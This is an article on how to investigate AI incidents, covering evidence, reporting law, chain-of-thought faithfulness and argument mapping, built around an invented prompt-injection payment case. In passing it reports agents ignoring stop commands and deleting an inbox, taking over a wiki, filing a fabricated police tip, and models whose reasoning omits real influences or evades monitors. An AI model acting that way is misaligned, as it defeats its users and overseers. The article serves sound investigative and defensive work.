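# Structuring Evidence and Inference in Investigations of AI Incidents

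## What an investigation of an AI incident has to establish

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. The system might be a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, or an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. Investigators infer what happened and why from evidence such as logs, model versions, interviews with staff, and transcripts of individual agent runs, which record inputs, outputs and tool calls.

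Not everyone would accept the words "or nearly does". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions and finds that they disagree on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database includes "near harm" events. The OECD, whose wording other organisations have borrowed, counts only events that lead to certain listed harms, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". The EU's AI Act defines only a "serious incident"; the European Commission (2025) acknowledged in draft guidance that the Act leaves "incident" undefined, though several other EU laws define it for their own sectors. The broader definition seems clearly better for finding causes, because a wrong payment that the bank happens to reject has the same causes as one that goes through. Aviation and health care collect near misses alongside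 accidents, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out.

People often use "investigation" loosely to include incident reports and database entries, which do different jobs. An incident report gives notice that something went wrong, and its author may not know why. A database entry classifies the event so that researchers can count it. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, on the assumption that reasonable people will classify the same event differently, and one scheme lets annotators mark a technical cause as "potential". That is fine for tracking trends but would be a poor basis for blaming a component. The entries also tend to lack the evidence needed to establish the cause. Ezell and colleagues note that contributions are voluntary and so usually leave out sensitive material such as the chain of thought, the text a model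 writes while reasoning, before it answers or acts.

A software postmortem is closer to an investigation of an AI incident. The engineers who run a service write one after an outage, with a timeline, the fix and a list of follow-up tasks. They know the system well, but they are examining their own work, and they can reasonably stop once the service works again. An investigator can't stop there, because a fix can work even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, rolling back a model update might fix a fault that had nothing to do with the update, because the rollback also restarted the agent with an empty memory.

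A plausible explanation of an AI incident can become the usual one without an investigation. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw, a program for operating AI agents, bulk-deleted the inbox of an alignment director at Meta who had told it not to act, and it ignored commands to stop. The usual explanation is that the instruction was lost through context compaction, when the software shortened a long conversation to fit the model's limits. That may well be right, but according to AI Investigations, an open online resource for practitioners, the explanation is the operator's own reconstruction and nobody else examined it. As of June 2026, the site had three case files on harmful agents and had found no published formal investigation for any of them.

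### The payment example

An invented case makes the reasoning easier to follow. A company's AI agent pays £40,000 into a supplier's closed account. The account number appears both in an email containing planted instructions and in an outdated supplier record. The provider had updated the model two days earlier, and someone had switched off an approval check that morning. There are three rival explanations:

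- **H1, the planted email.** The agent followed instructions that an outsider had placed in the email, a technique known as prompt injection.
- **H2, changed behaviour after the update.** The new version of the model handled the task differently from the old one, and the difference sent the money astray.
- **H3, an ordinary misreading of the old record.** The agent took an outdated entry for a current one, as it might have done on any other day.

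All of these are plausible. Ezell and colleagues describe an exploit in which testers extracted sensitive data from Microsoft's Copilot agent through malicious instructions in an email. They also cite the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. H3 requires only a database that nobody had cleaned up.

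The account number, which anyone would look at first, doesn't distinguish H1 from H3, because the agent could have copied it from either place. The date of the update is suggestive, but an agent that makes payments every day will make some shortly after an update, whatever the update did.

The disabled check is a different kind of fact. It has no bearing on why the agent chose that account; it helps to explain why nobody caught the choice. It is a joint condition, one that can be true together with H1, H2 or H3, and an investigator who entered it as a fourth hypothesis would be forcing a choice between things that don't compete. (The three rivals can blend too, since an update might make a model readier to obey a planted email. It is still worth stating them separately first, because each one predicts different evidence.)

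### Five questions that need separate answers

An investigation first has to establish what happened: which payment was made, when, to which account, and after which steps. This mostly means working out the order of events, which people can often agree on even when they disagree about everything else.

The investigation must next establish which component caused the incident. "The AI" is too coarse an answer, because the agent consists of a model plus the software that feeds it text and carries out its commands, and it operates alongside the mail system, the supplier database and the approval system. Any of these could have gone wrong while the rest worked as designed. The investigator should also wait until the end of the inquiry to classify the case. AI Investigations points out that whether an agent acted by itself, served as somebody's instrument or came under attack is usually what the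 inquiry has to find out.

Identifying the responsible component does not establish why it behaved as it did. If the evidence shows that the model, and no other component, produced the wrong account number, H1, H2 and H3 all remain possible.

Responsibility is a further question, and only partly a factual one, because it depends on who owed what to whom. The employee who switched off the approval check may have been following an order, and the provider may or may not have warned customers about the update. Two investigators could agree on every event and still disagree about responsibility because they read the contract differently.

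Then there is the question of what would prevent a repeat, which people easily run together with the question of cause. Switching the approval check back on would probably stop the next payment of this kind under any of the three hypotheses. The company can do that on the first afternoon, knowing nothing about which is true. The same fact makes a successful remedy weak evidence about the cause. (Whether the check would have stopped *this* payment is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and needs evidence of its own.)

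### From observation to finding

An observation is something anyone with access can check, such as a log entry for a £40,000 payment at 10:42. A finding is a conclusion that investigators state and are prepared to defend, such as "the planted email led the agent to pay the wrong account". Intermediate inferences, such as "the log is complete" or "the agent had read the email", connect observations to findings. They are easy to skip because they feel like part of the observation to the person making them.

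Suppose the transcript contains the text of the email, followed by the command that made the payment. To reach H1 from this evidence, an investigator has to infer that the transcript is complete and in the right order, that the model acted on the planted instruction and did not merely have it in its context, and that the account number came from the instruction rather than the supplier record. Someone who is 90 per cent sure of each step, given the ones before it, should be only about 73 per cent sure that all three hold (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The third step surely deserves less than 90 per cent, because the number has two possible sources.

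Counter-evidence comes in two kinds, which call for different responses. Rebutting evidence indicates that a claim is false. If the payment system shows that the agent issued the payment command before the email arrived, that is strong evidence against H1. Undercutting evidence indicates that the support offered for a claim is unreliable. If the clock that stamped the transcript was an hour off, the apparent order of events no longer supports H1, but the clock error is not evidence that H1 is false. A common mistake is to treat undercutting evidence as rebutting evidence and conclude, once the transcript has been discredited, that the email was not the cause.

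Counter-evidence can itself be countered. Suppose a manager later asks the agent why it paid that account, and it answers that it used the supplier record. Taken at face value, the answer rebuts H1. But AI Investigations cautions that an agent's statements about itself are artifacts rather than testimony, because they are further outputs of the system under examination and may not match what happened during the run. That caution undercuts the rebuttal, so H1 is as well supported as it was before the manager asked.

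### What the law requires in December 2026

Legislators have begun to demand some of this reasoning. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident to national authorities as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. A serious incident means a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report no later than 15 days after learning of the incident, or 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate without delay, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter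 the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes, as rolling back the model in the payment example would.

It is unclear whether anyone owes this duty yet. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act with effect from 27 July. It postponed the classification of high-risk systems and the main duties attached to them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Article 73 is not among the postponed provisions, and the general starting date in the amended text, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, is still 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats Article 73 as applicable since August to providers of AI in regulated products.

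Article 73 formally applies in December 2026, but it probably binds very few providers, perhaps none, for two reasons. The rules that decide which systems count as high-risk have been postponed. And under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly after them, with a separate 2030 deadline for systems meant for public authorities. Read literally, this exemption applies to almost every high-risk system on sale today.

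The requirements are firmer for the companies behind the largest models. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body, without undue delay. That chapter has applied since August 2025, and the National Law Review confirms that the Omnibus did not delay it. Most of the detail is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the Commission regards the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Signatories agree to report the chain of events and a root cause analysis.

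The threshold remains uncertain even here. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, could not find any part of the statutory definition that the episode clearly met. Hennis also notes that the Act does not mention near misses, but the Code mentions them three times, for instance as grounds for a signatory to reassess its whole safety framework.

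California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most capable, or "frontier", AI models. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers tampering with or theft of model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers cases where a model, outside a test designed to elicit deception, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is harmed.

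The payment example very likely triggers none of these duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* does not list paying suppliers among the high-risk uses, and sending £40,000 to the wrong account is far from catastrophic. The company would be investigating for its own benefit or its insurer's.

Where the duties do apply, they presuppose conclusions about causes. Article 73 depends on a causal link, the Code calls for a root cause, and most of the Californian categories depend on what an event resulted in. None of them prescribes a method for reaching these conclusions. AI Investigations observes that Article 73 mandates an investigation but specifies no methodology. Ezell and colleagues made the same complaint in 2025 about a draft of the Code, saying that the EU had not described how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to base it on. Fernández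 Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 did not fix this and that it assumes a single system and a simple one-to-one line of causation. They are concerned with interactions among many agents, but one-to-one causation is a poor fit even for the payment example, which involves only one. Even if H1 is correct, the planted email and the missing check both belong in the explanation, and a form with room for one root cause gives the investigator no guidance on which to write down.

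## Which records can be relied on

The records limit what any method of investigation can establish. Suppose the company's logs in the payment example contain the payment command but not the text in the agent's context when it issued the command. The investigator then can't tell whether the agent had read the planted email, however carefully they reason about the command.

### What each investigator can reach

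Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, sort investigations by what the investigator can get hold of, and treat the type of AI system as secondary. They distinguish three levels of access:

- **White-box access** covers the model's internals and history: its weights (the numbers that training produced), saved checkpoints, training data and training settings. Usually only the provider has this.
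- **Grey-box access** covers the deployment records: logs, prompts, tool calls, settings, and the retrieval store, meaning the documents in which the system looks things up. A company that runs somebody else's model is normally in this position.
- **Black-box access** covers inputs, outputs and timing. A regulator who arrives from outside typically starts here.

Real access is patchier than this, as they acknowledge. Someone may hold the logs but not the standing instructions that the agent was following.

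In practice, the value of a set of records depends on which hypotheses it can distinguish. In the payment example, the company has grey-box access, and its own logs might distinguish H1 (the planted email) from H3 (the misread supplier record), since both concern what the agent read and did. Testing H2 (changed behaviour after the update) depends on seeing how the old version of the model would have handled the same task, which the company can do only if the provider still offers that version.

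Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the levels with an invented case of their own. An AI adviser at a financial firm steers clients toward a fraudulent product for several weeks, then triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the retrieval store, prompt injection, a model update or a weakness in the authorisation of tools. Three parties investigate:

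- The provider uses techniques that estimate which training examples influenced an output, and links the steering to poisoned examples. It reports this with high confidence.
- The firm finds that the suspect document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the policy checks ran as configured. That supports a medium-confidence finding.
- The regulator builds a substitute model that imitates the adviser and shows that the harmful behaviour was systematic. It can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or in the text that the model received, so its confidence is low. By this time the provider has also updated the model.

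The case shows well how one event can support different conclusions, but the grades are not measurements. Dehghantanha and Homayoun made up the facts, and they say that nobody has evaluated their workflow across real investigations. They also describe the training-data techniques as approximate and hard to reproduce, which is difficult to reconcile with "high confidence". The three parties are also grading different claims. The regulator could be nearly certain from client transcripts alone that the adviser recommended a fraudulent product, since only the cause is in doubt.

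The grades also leave out conflicts of interest. The provider has the best evidence and may well be liable. If it had used the same techniques and reported that its training data were clean, an outsider would have good reason to want a second opinion.

### What disappears first

Digital investigators have long collected the shortest-lived evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this "order of volatility" to AI systems, starting with what vanishes fastest:

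1. The model's internal state in the memory of the chips that run it, which the next request may overwrite
2. The context window, meaning all the text in front of the model at that moment
3. Network traffic and tool calls in transit
4. The working memory of the computer that runs the agent software
5. Logs of requests and responses
6. The retrieval store
7. Saved traces of the agent's actions, and its stored memory
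8. Weights and checkpoints
9. Training data, and the history of how the model was built

The rule is to work down the list and collect whatever is reachable. By the time anyone notices an incident, it is usually too late to collect the top few items unless somebody had already set up logging or capture. The items at the bottom last much longer, but the provider holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun conclude that the evidence best able to explain an incident is often the hardest for the first affected party to reach.

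This is true of their own case, because the cause lay in the training data, but it is only partly true of the payment example. There, the context window would best distinguish H1 from H3, and the company could have kept a copy by logging it. The company depends on the provider only for testing H2.

The supplier record is also fragile, because a conscientious clerk will correct the account number as soon as the mistake comes to light. Unless someone copies the record first or the database keeps its history, the correction will erase the main evidence for H3.

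Logs last only as long as the company's retention policy allows. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security firm Mitiga, gives two examples of how long they may be needed. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days would have had none left from either incident by then.

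The US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance in October 2026 for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, it recommends keeping model weights, checkpoints, logs, reasoning traces and any tool calls the system rejected. Rejected calls are easy to overlook, but if the agent had tried to pay the same closed account an hour before the planted email arrived, and the bank had refused, H1 would look much weaker.

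NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" by the agent's uninstructed actions, and counts actions that result from prompt injection as instructed. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The payment would therefore fall outside the definition under H1, but might fall within it under H2 or H3. The company can't know which hypothesis is true until it has investigated, so it should keep the evidence whether or not the payment turns out to fit the definition.

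### Custody, and which model acted

A chain of custody is a record of who has handled a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. For a file that doesn't change, the investigator computes a hash, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly differ if anyone alters the file, and later recomputes it to compare the two. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed hashing to establish that a model under investigation is the authentic one. They considered it more reliable than watermarks, which people can tamper with or forge.

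A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the copy since collection, but not that the record was accurate when the investigator collected it. This limitation applies to the altered transcripts in the 2026 Hugging Face incident. For a database that changes every day, the best available evidence is often a dated snapshot. A snapshot taken on Thursday may not show what the database contained on Tuesday, when, for example, a payment under investigation was sent.

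The company's logs probably contain a version string, which is the model name that the provider's service reported for each request. This name may not be enough to identify the model, because the provider may have updated the model without changing the name, or sent some requests to a different model.

Researchers run into the same difficulty. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a considerably higher score for DeepSeek-R1 than an earlier study did. One of the three explanations Young suggests is that the service may have updated the model in the meantime. Young had fixed the random seed and turned off random sampling, but neither precaution shows which weights produced an answer.

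Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose closing this gap with "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a piece of behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieval store and serving conditions that produced it. They describe it as a missing capability and don't specify a mechanism. The provider could, for example, attach a digitally signed hash of the weights and settings to every response, which the customer could then store.

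With a record like that, the company in the payment example could check whether the new version of the model handled the payment, as H2 requires. The provider released the update two days before the payment but may have moved customers over gradually. If the attestation showed that the old version handled the payment, H2 would be false. If it showed the new version, H2 could still be true, but the investigator would need to determine whether the update made a difference. Without attestation, anyone who tests the model has to assume that it is the one that acted.

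### Evidence in the vendor's hands

NIST heard related complaints at a workshop in May 2026, which more than 400 people attended, and published a summary on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. The agency's notice, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), names monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for further work. Press accounts are more specific. ExecutiveGov describes several problems for evidence:

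- AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so an incident can be hard to reproduce.
- Conventional monitoring covers networks, devices and user identities, and may miss prompt injection or a change in the model's behaviour.
- Model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control the technical records, and the way an organisation bought the system can limit its access to them.

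Participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to supply evidence. This is probably the most practical suggestion, since a company has much more leverage over a provider before it signs than after an incident in which £40,000 goes missing. Even with such contracts, MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* points out that the prompts, outputs and tool records investigators need may contain sensitive information that the company has reason to protect or delete.

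Fragmented logging makes these problems worse. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Report Examines Barriers to Monitoring AI Systems* lists it among the challenges identified in a separate NIST report from March. In the payment example, the mail system, the supplier database, the agent software and the bank each keep their own log, perhaps with their own clock.

In NIST's (2026) workshop programme, Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, argues that forensics will "collapse" unless someone captures a "reproducibility envelope" before the incident. Lambros has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is consistent with the order of volatility, in which the most volatile records, including the context window, survive only if somebody planned to keep them.

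### Does the chain of thought give the real reasons?

If the agent's chain of thought contained the words "the email says to use this account", most people would consider H1 proven. They would be assuming that the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the action.

Researchers can test this by giving a model a reason to change its answer and then checking whether its chain of thought mentions that reason. Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. One hint was a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought had relied on the hint.

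The experiment took 41,832 runs, and the five text hints influenced 10,276 answers. The sixth hint only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the main comparison. Claude judged that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those 10,276 answers. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

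Young also ran the same answers through another classifier, which searched for telltale phrases and passed the unclear cases to a panel of three models. It put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent. The two methods disagree much more about some hints than others:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
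| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor hint is very large, probably partly because the phrase search accepted any mention of the professor, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. An investigator has to make the same distinction. A chain of thought that mentions the planted email is good evidence that the email was in the agent's context, but much weaker evidence that the email caused the payment.

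The percentages don't transfer directly to an agent that pays invoices, because the hints were blunt and the tasks were exam questions. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so a few of the "influenced" answers may have changed by chance. Still, even at the average acknowledgement rate of about 70 per cent, the reasoning left out a real influence in roughly three cases out of ten. If the agent's chain of thought never mentions the email, that is therefore only weak evidence against H1.

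Other studies suggest that whether a model mentions a cue depends on the type of model and the type of cue. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than other models do. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. An outdated supplier record would have looked like ordinary, helpful information to the agent, so if this pattern holds, the chain of thought would be least informative about H3.

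A chain of thought can be useful for spotting bad behaviour without explaining it. In one experiment in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a monitor correctly identified the answers that had changed after an appeal to authority, but seven analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Another experiment, on security vulnerabilities, produced evidence of what the models represented internally and of its influence on the output, yet a monitor did no better than always guessing the most common answer. A monitor that raises the alarm is enough for a company that wants to stop bad payments, but an investigator who has to explain why a payment happened also needs the chain of thought to be faithful.

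The reasoning of the newest models may be harder to monitor than that of the models Young tested. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that OpenAI acknowledged a substantial decrease in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier models but that its reasoning remained legible. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

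The company may not have the raw chain of thought. Davies and Bearman explain that developers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. The final answer is a poor substitute for the reasoning. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. A transcript that keeps only the agent's final messages could omit most of what the reasoning would have revealed.

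### Asking the agent afterwards

When a manager asks the agent the next morning why it paid that account, the language model writes a plausible answer from the text the software gives it, which is the question and whatever remains of the earlier transcript. The answer may read like a recollection, but the internal state that produced the payment was at the top of the order of volatility and no longer exists. A different model with the same transcript could write an answer about as plausible.

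The answer may carry some information about the original decision, because the same model rereading exactly the same text will recompute much of the same internal state. But the manager can't tell from the reply whether the model is drawing on that state or just composing a sensible story. Often the model or the text is no longer the same anyway, because the provider has updated the model or the software has shortened the conversation.

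Young's study did not test explanations requested later. The nearest evidence is the gap between reasoning and final answers, which appeared within a single run, while the hint was still in the model's context. There is no obvious reason to expect an explanation written a day later to be more complete. The manager's wording could also distort the explanation. A question such as "Did you use the old supplier record?" suggests an answer, and the professor hint was among the most effective at changing the answers of Young's models.

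The TechRadar piece recommends relying on the logs of the system that received the agent's commands. That is a sensible default, although the agent's own account can still provide leads. If the agent says it used the supplier record, the investigator can check the database log to see whether the agent opened that record before 10:42. According to the National Law Review, the October guidance similarly calls for humans to verify the key facts and for models from a different family to cross-check them.

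### Questions to ask of each record

All of the questions below look for undercutting evidence, not rebutting evidence.

| Record in the payment example | Questions that could undercut it |
|---|---|
| Transcript of the run | Is it complete, or did the software shorten it? Does its clock agree with the payment system's? Could the agent, or anyone else, have edited it? |
| Planted email | Did this copy come from the mail server or from someone who forwarded it? Is it the same text that the agent received, including any hidden text? |
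| Supplier record | Did anyone correct it after the payment? Did the agent read this record or an older stored copy? |
| Payment log | Does 10:42 mark the agent's command or the bank's processing? Could a person or another program have used the agent's login? |
| Version string and update notice | Could the provider have changed the model without changing the name? Did the update reach every customer on the same day? |
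| Settings log for the approval check | Does it identify a person or only a shared account? Did the change take effect at once? |
| Chain of thought | Is it the raw text or a summary? Does it state where the account number came from, or is the investigator filling that in? |
| The agent's later explanation | Did the same version of the model write it? How much of the original transcript did it have? Did the question suggest the answer? |
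| Interviews with staff | Had the person already read the transcript or heard the usual explanation? Could they be blamed for the disabled check? |

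## The case for drawing the argument

An investigator who has decided which records to trust still has to reason from them to a finding, and accident reports tend to leave that reasoning out. Johnson and Holloway, in *A Technique for Showing Causal Arguments in Accident Reports*, describe the usual format as a factual narrative, an analysis, a list of conclusions and a set of recommendations. The evidence is detailed and the findings are clear, but readers who want to know why the investigators drew one conclusion and not another often have to reconstruct the argument themselves.

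Not every reader needs the argument. According to *Feedback and the Presentation of Incident Reports*, a chapter of Johnson's handbook on incident reporting, operators mostly want precise summaries and guidance, whereas investigators and lawyers want to know the reasons for a report's conclusions about causes. Anyone can read prose, but it can be vague about key details, so it suits the first group better than the second. In the payment example, the clerk who maintains the supplier records only needs to know what to fix, while the insurer deciding whether to cover the £40,000 needs the argument.

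An argument map is a diagram that links evidence to claims and shows which items support or oppose which. Each step gets its own box, so a step without support is visible as a gap. In prose, the word "therefore" can hide that gap from a tired reader. A map also helps people find the step on which they disagree, which may not be the one they have been arguing about.

### Wigmore's charts and Toulmin's model

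John Henry Wigmore, an American legal scholar, introduced charts of this kind in 1913 to help lawyers make sense of the evidence in a trial. Each symbol stands for one claim, lines show which claims support which, and a numbered list gives the text of each claim. Kadane and Schum later applied a modernised version to the trial of Sacco and Vanzetti, which ended in their conviction for killing a payroll guard during a robbery. Wieten, Bex and colleagues, in *Deductive and abductive argumentation based on information graphs*, reproduce the part of the chart that concerns Sacco's behaviour on arrest. It starts from the testimony of two police officers and runs as follows:

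1. Sacco tried to put his hand under his overcoat.
2. He intended to draw a concealed weapon.
3. He intended to use it on the officers.
4. He intended to escape.
5. He knew he had committed a criminal act.
6. He knew he had been involved in a robbery and shooting.
7. He knew he had been involved in this particular robbery and shooting.
8. He fired the shots that killed the guard.

The chart divides "he reached for his gun because he knew what he had done" into eight steps, counting the one from the testimony to the hand movement, although it sounds like a single step in a courtroom. The step from claim 5 to claim 6 looks especially weak, since a man might have many other crimes on his conscience. For the defence, Sacco denied the hand movement, which counts against claim 1, and testified that he had believed the arrest was about politics, which counts against claim 6.

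The lines in Wigmore's charts don't show *why* one claim supports the next. Kadane and Schum stated some of the underlying assumptions in their text, but not in the chart. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin made these assumptions a separate part of the argument. *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond* (Hahn, Madsen and Reed, 2022) summarises his scheme as a fact (the datum) supporting a claim through a warrant, which may have further backing. Toulmin also allowed for a rebuttal, meaning the circumstances in which the warrant would not apply.

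In Toulmin's best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda (datum). People born in Bermuda are generally British subjects (warrant) because of certain statutes (backing), so Harry is presumably a British subject (claim), unless both his parents were aliens (rebuttal). Despite its name, this kind of rebuttal is closer to undercutting evidence than to rebutting evidence, because it stops the warrant from applying but Harry might still be a British subject for some other reason.

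The warrant is the part of an argument that investigators of AI incidents are most likely to leave unstated. Suppose the datum is that the planted email appears in the transcript just before the payment command, and the claim is that the agent acted on the email. The warrant would have to be something like "when an agent has an instruction in its context and then acts, it is usually acting on that instruction". This is obviously doubtful once written down, because an agent's context may contain dozens of instructions that it ignores. The natural backing would be tests of how often this model obeys planted instructions in emails, but investigators are unlikely to think of asking for those tests while the warrant is unstated.

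### The Omaha school bus

Johnson and Holloway tried out mapping on a crash that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had investigated. On 13 October 2001, a school bus carrying 27 children and four adults was driving through roadworks near Omaha, Nebraska, where the lanes were narrow and shifted to one side. It met a coach coming the other way, veered right, hit the barrier, broke through the bridge railing and fell about 49 feet into a creek. Three children and one adult died.

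The Board published 22 findings. The majority concluded that the probable cause was the Nebraska Department of Roads' failure to recognise and correct the hazardous conditions in the work zone. They listed the driver's unfamiliarity with the bus and inability to keep it in its lane as contributing factors. Vice Chairman Rosenker dissented. He thought, as the Board's staff had proposed, that the primary cause was the driver's inability to stay in lane when faced with a real or apparent threat of a head-on collision. But he accepted everything else in the report, including all 22 findings.

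Johnson and Holloway took each statement about causes and drew links to the findings that supported it (marked "+") or weakened it (marked "−"). The maps of the two positions overlap heavily:

| Findings | The road department as probable cause (majority) | The driver as primary cause (dissent) |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 10, 12, 13: little room for error, a misleading view of oncoming traffic, poor traffic controls, a need for near-perfect driving | Support | Support |
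| 9: witnesses disagreed about whether the coach had left its lane | Weakens | Supports |
| 5, 11, 14, 15, 16: tight tolerances, the speed limit, the traffic plan, the siting of the lane shift, inadequate inspections | Support | No link |
| 4, 8: the driver didn't know this bus, and behaved as if expecting a head-on collision | No link | Support |

Of the other nine findings, two concern the barrier's failure to stop the bus, and seven have no link to any of the causes.

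Five findings therefore support both positions, because a road that demands near-perfect driving is a reason to blame its designers and also explains how a driver lost control.

When Johnson and Holloway added passages from the Board's analysis to the map of the dissent, they found that much of the disagreement concerned one principle. The report states that if "a representative segment of the population" has some limitation, highway engineers must design around it. The majority thought the crash and the faults in the road were enough to establish a significant risk. Rosenker pointed to the work zone's accident history and to the vehicles that had passed through safely. In Toulmin's terms, they agreed on the data but disagreed about the warrant, specifically about how many drivers have to cope with a bad road before the fault lies with the one who doesn't. It would be hard to extract this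 point from nearly 100 pages of prose.

A map can't settle that sort of disagreement, because the disagreement is partly about responsibility. Johnson and Holloway thought the balance of argument favoured the majority, but they had worked only from the official report, and they acknowledged that it would have been remarkable for them to find for the minority on that basis. They also drew the maps after the Board had voted. The exercise shows that mapping can locate a disagreement, but only trials can show whether investigators who draw maps reach better conclusions.

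### The payment example as a map

The map below sets out the argument for H1, the hypothesis that the planted email caused the payment. F is the finding, I1 and I2 are intermediate inferences, and E1 to E3 are observations. "Because" introduces support, "but" introduces rebutting evidence (R1), and "unless" introduces an undercutter (U1 to U3). For this example, the bank's log is assumed to show the refused payment imagined earlier, an hour before the planted email arrived.

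```
F   The planted email led the agent to pay the closed account
└─ because I2  The agent took the account number from the email
   ├─ because I1  The agent had read the email when it paid
   │  ├─ because E1  In the transcript, the email's text comes
   │  │              before the payment command
   │  └─ unless  U1  The software changed the order when it
   │                 shortened the transcript
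   ├─ because E2  The number in the payment matches the email
   │  └─ unless  U2  The agent could have got the same number
   │                 from the supplier record
   └─ but     R1  The agent was already trying to pay this
      │           account before the email arrived
      ├─ because E3  The bank's log shows the refused payment
      └─ unless  U3  Another program was using the agent's login
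```

I2 is weakly supported even without R1. The supplier record contains the same number, so U2 cancels E2, and the only support left for I2 is that the agent had read the email. Readers could easily miss this problem in a prose report that said, "The agent read the planted email and then paid the account named in it." That sentence could also be true under H3 (the misread supplier record).

The map also shows what evidence would help. The investigator needs something that would be present if the number came from the email and probably absent otherwise. For example, the account number might have a space in the middle in the email but not in the database. If the payment command has the space, that is the first real support for I2.

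Unlike the other two undercutters, U3 attacks the counter-evidence. If another program made the refused payment, R1 fails, but I2 is no stronger than it was before anyone looked at the bank's log.

### Starting from the argument that failed

Part of the argument map sometimes exists before the incident, in the system's safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given setting. A serious failure calls some part of that argument into question, so an investigator can search it for the part that was wrong. *Failure Analysis and the Safety-Case Lifecycle* (Greenwell, Strunk and Knight, 2004) builds a framework for analysing failures on this idea and illustrates it with the failure history of an air-traffic-control safety system.

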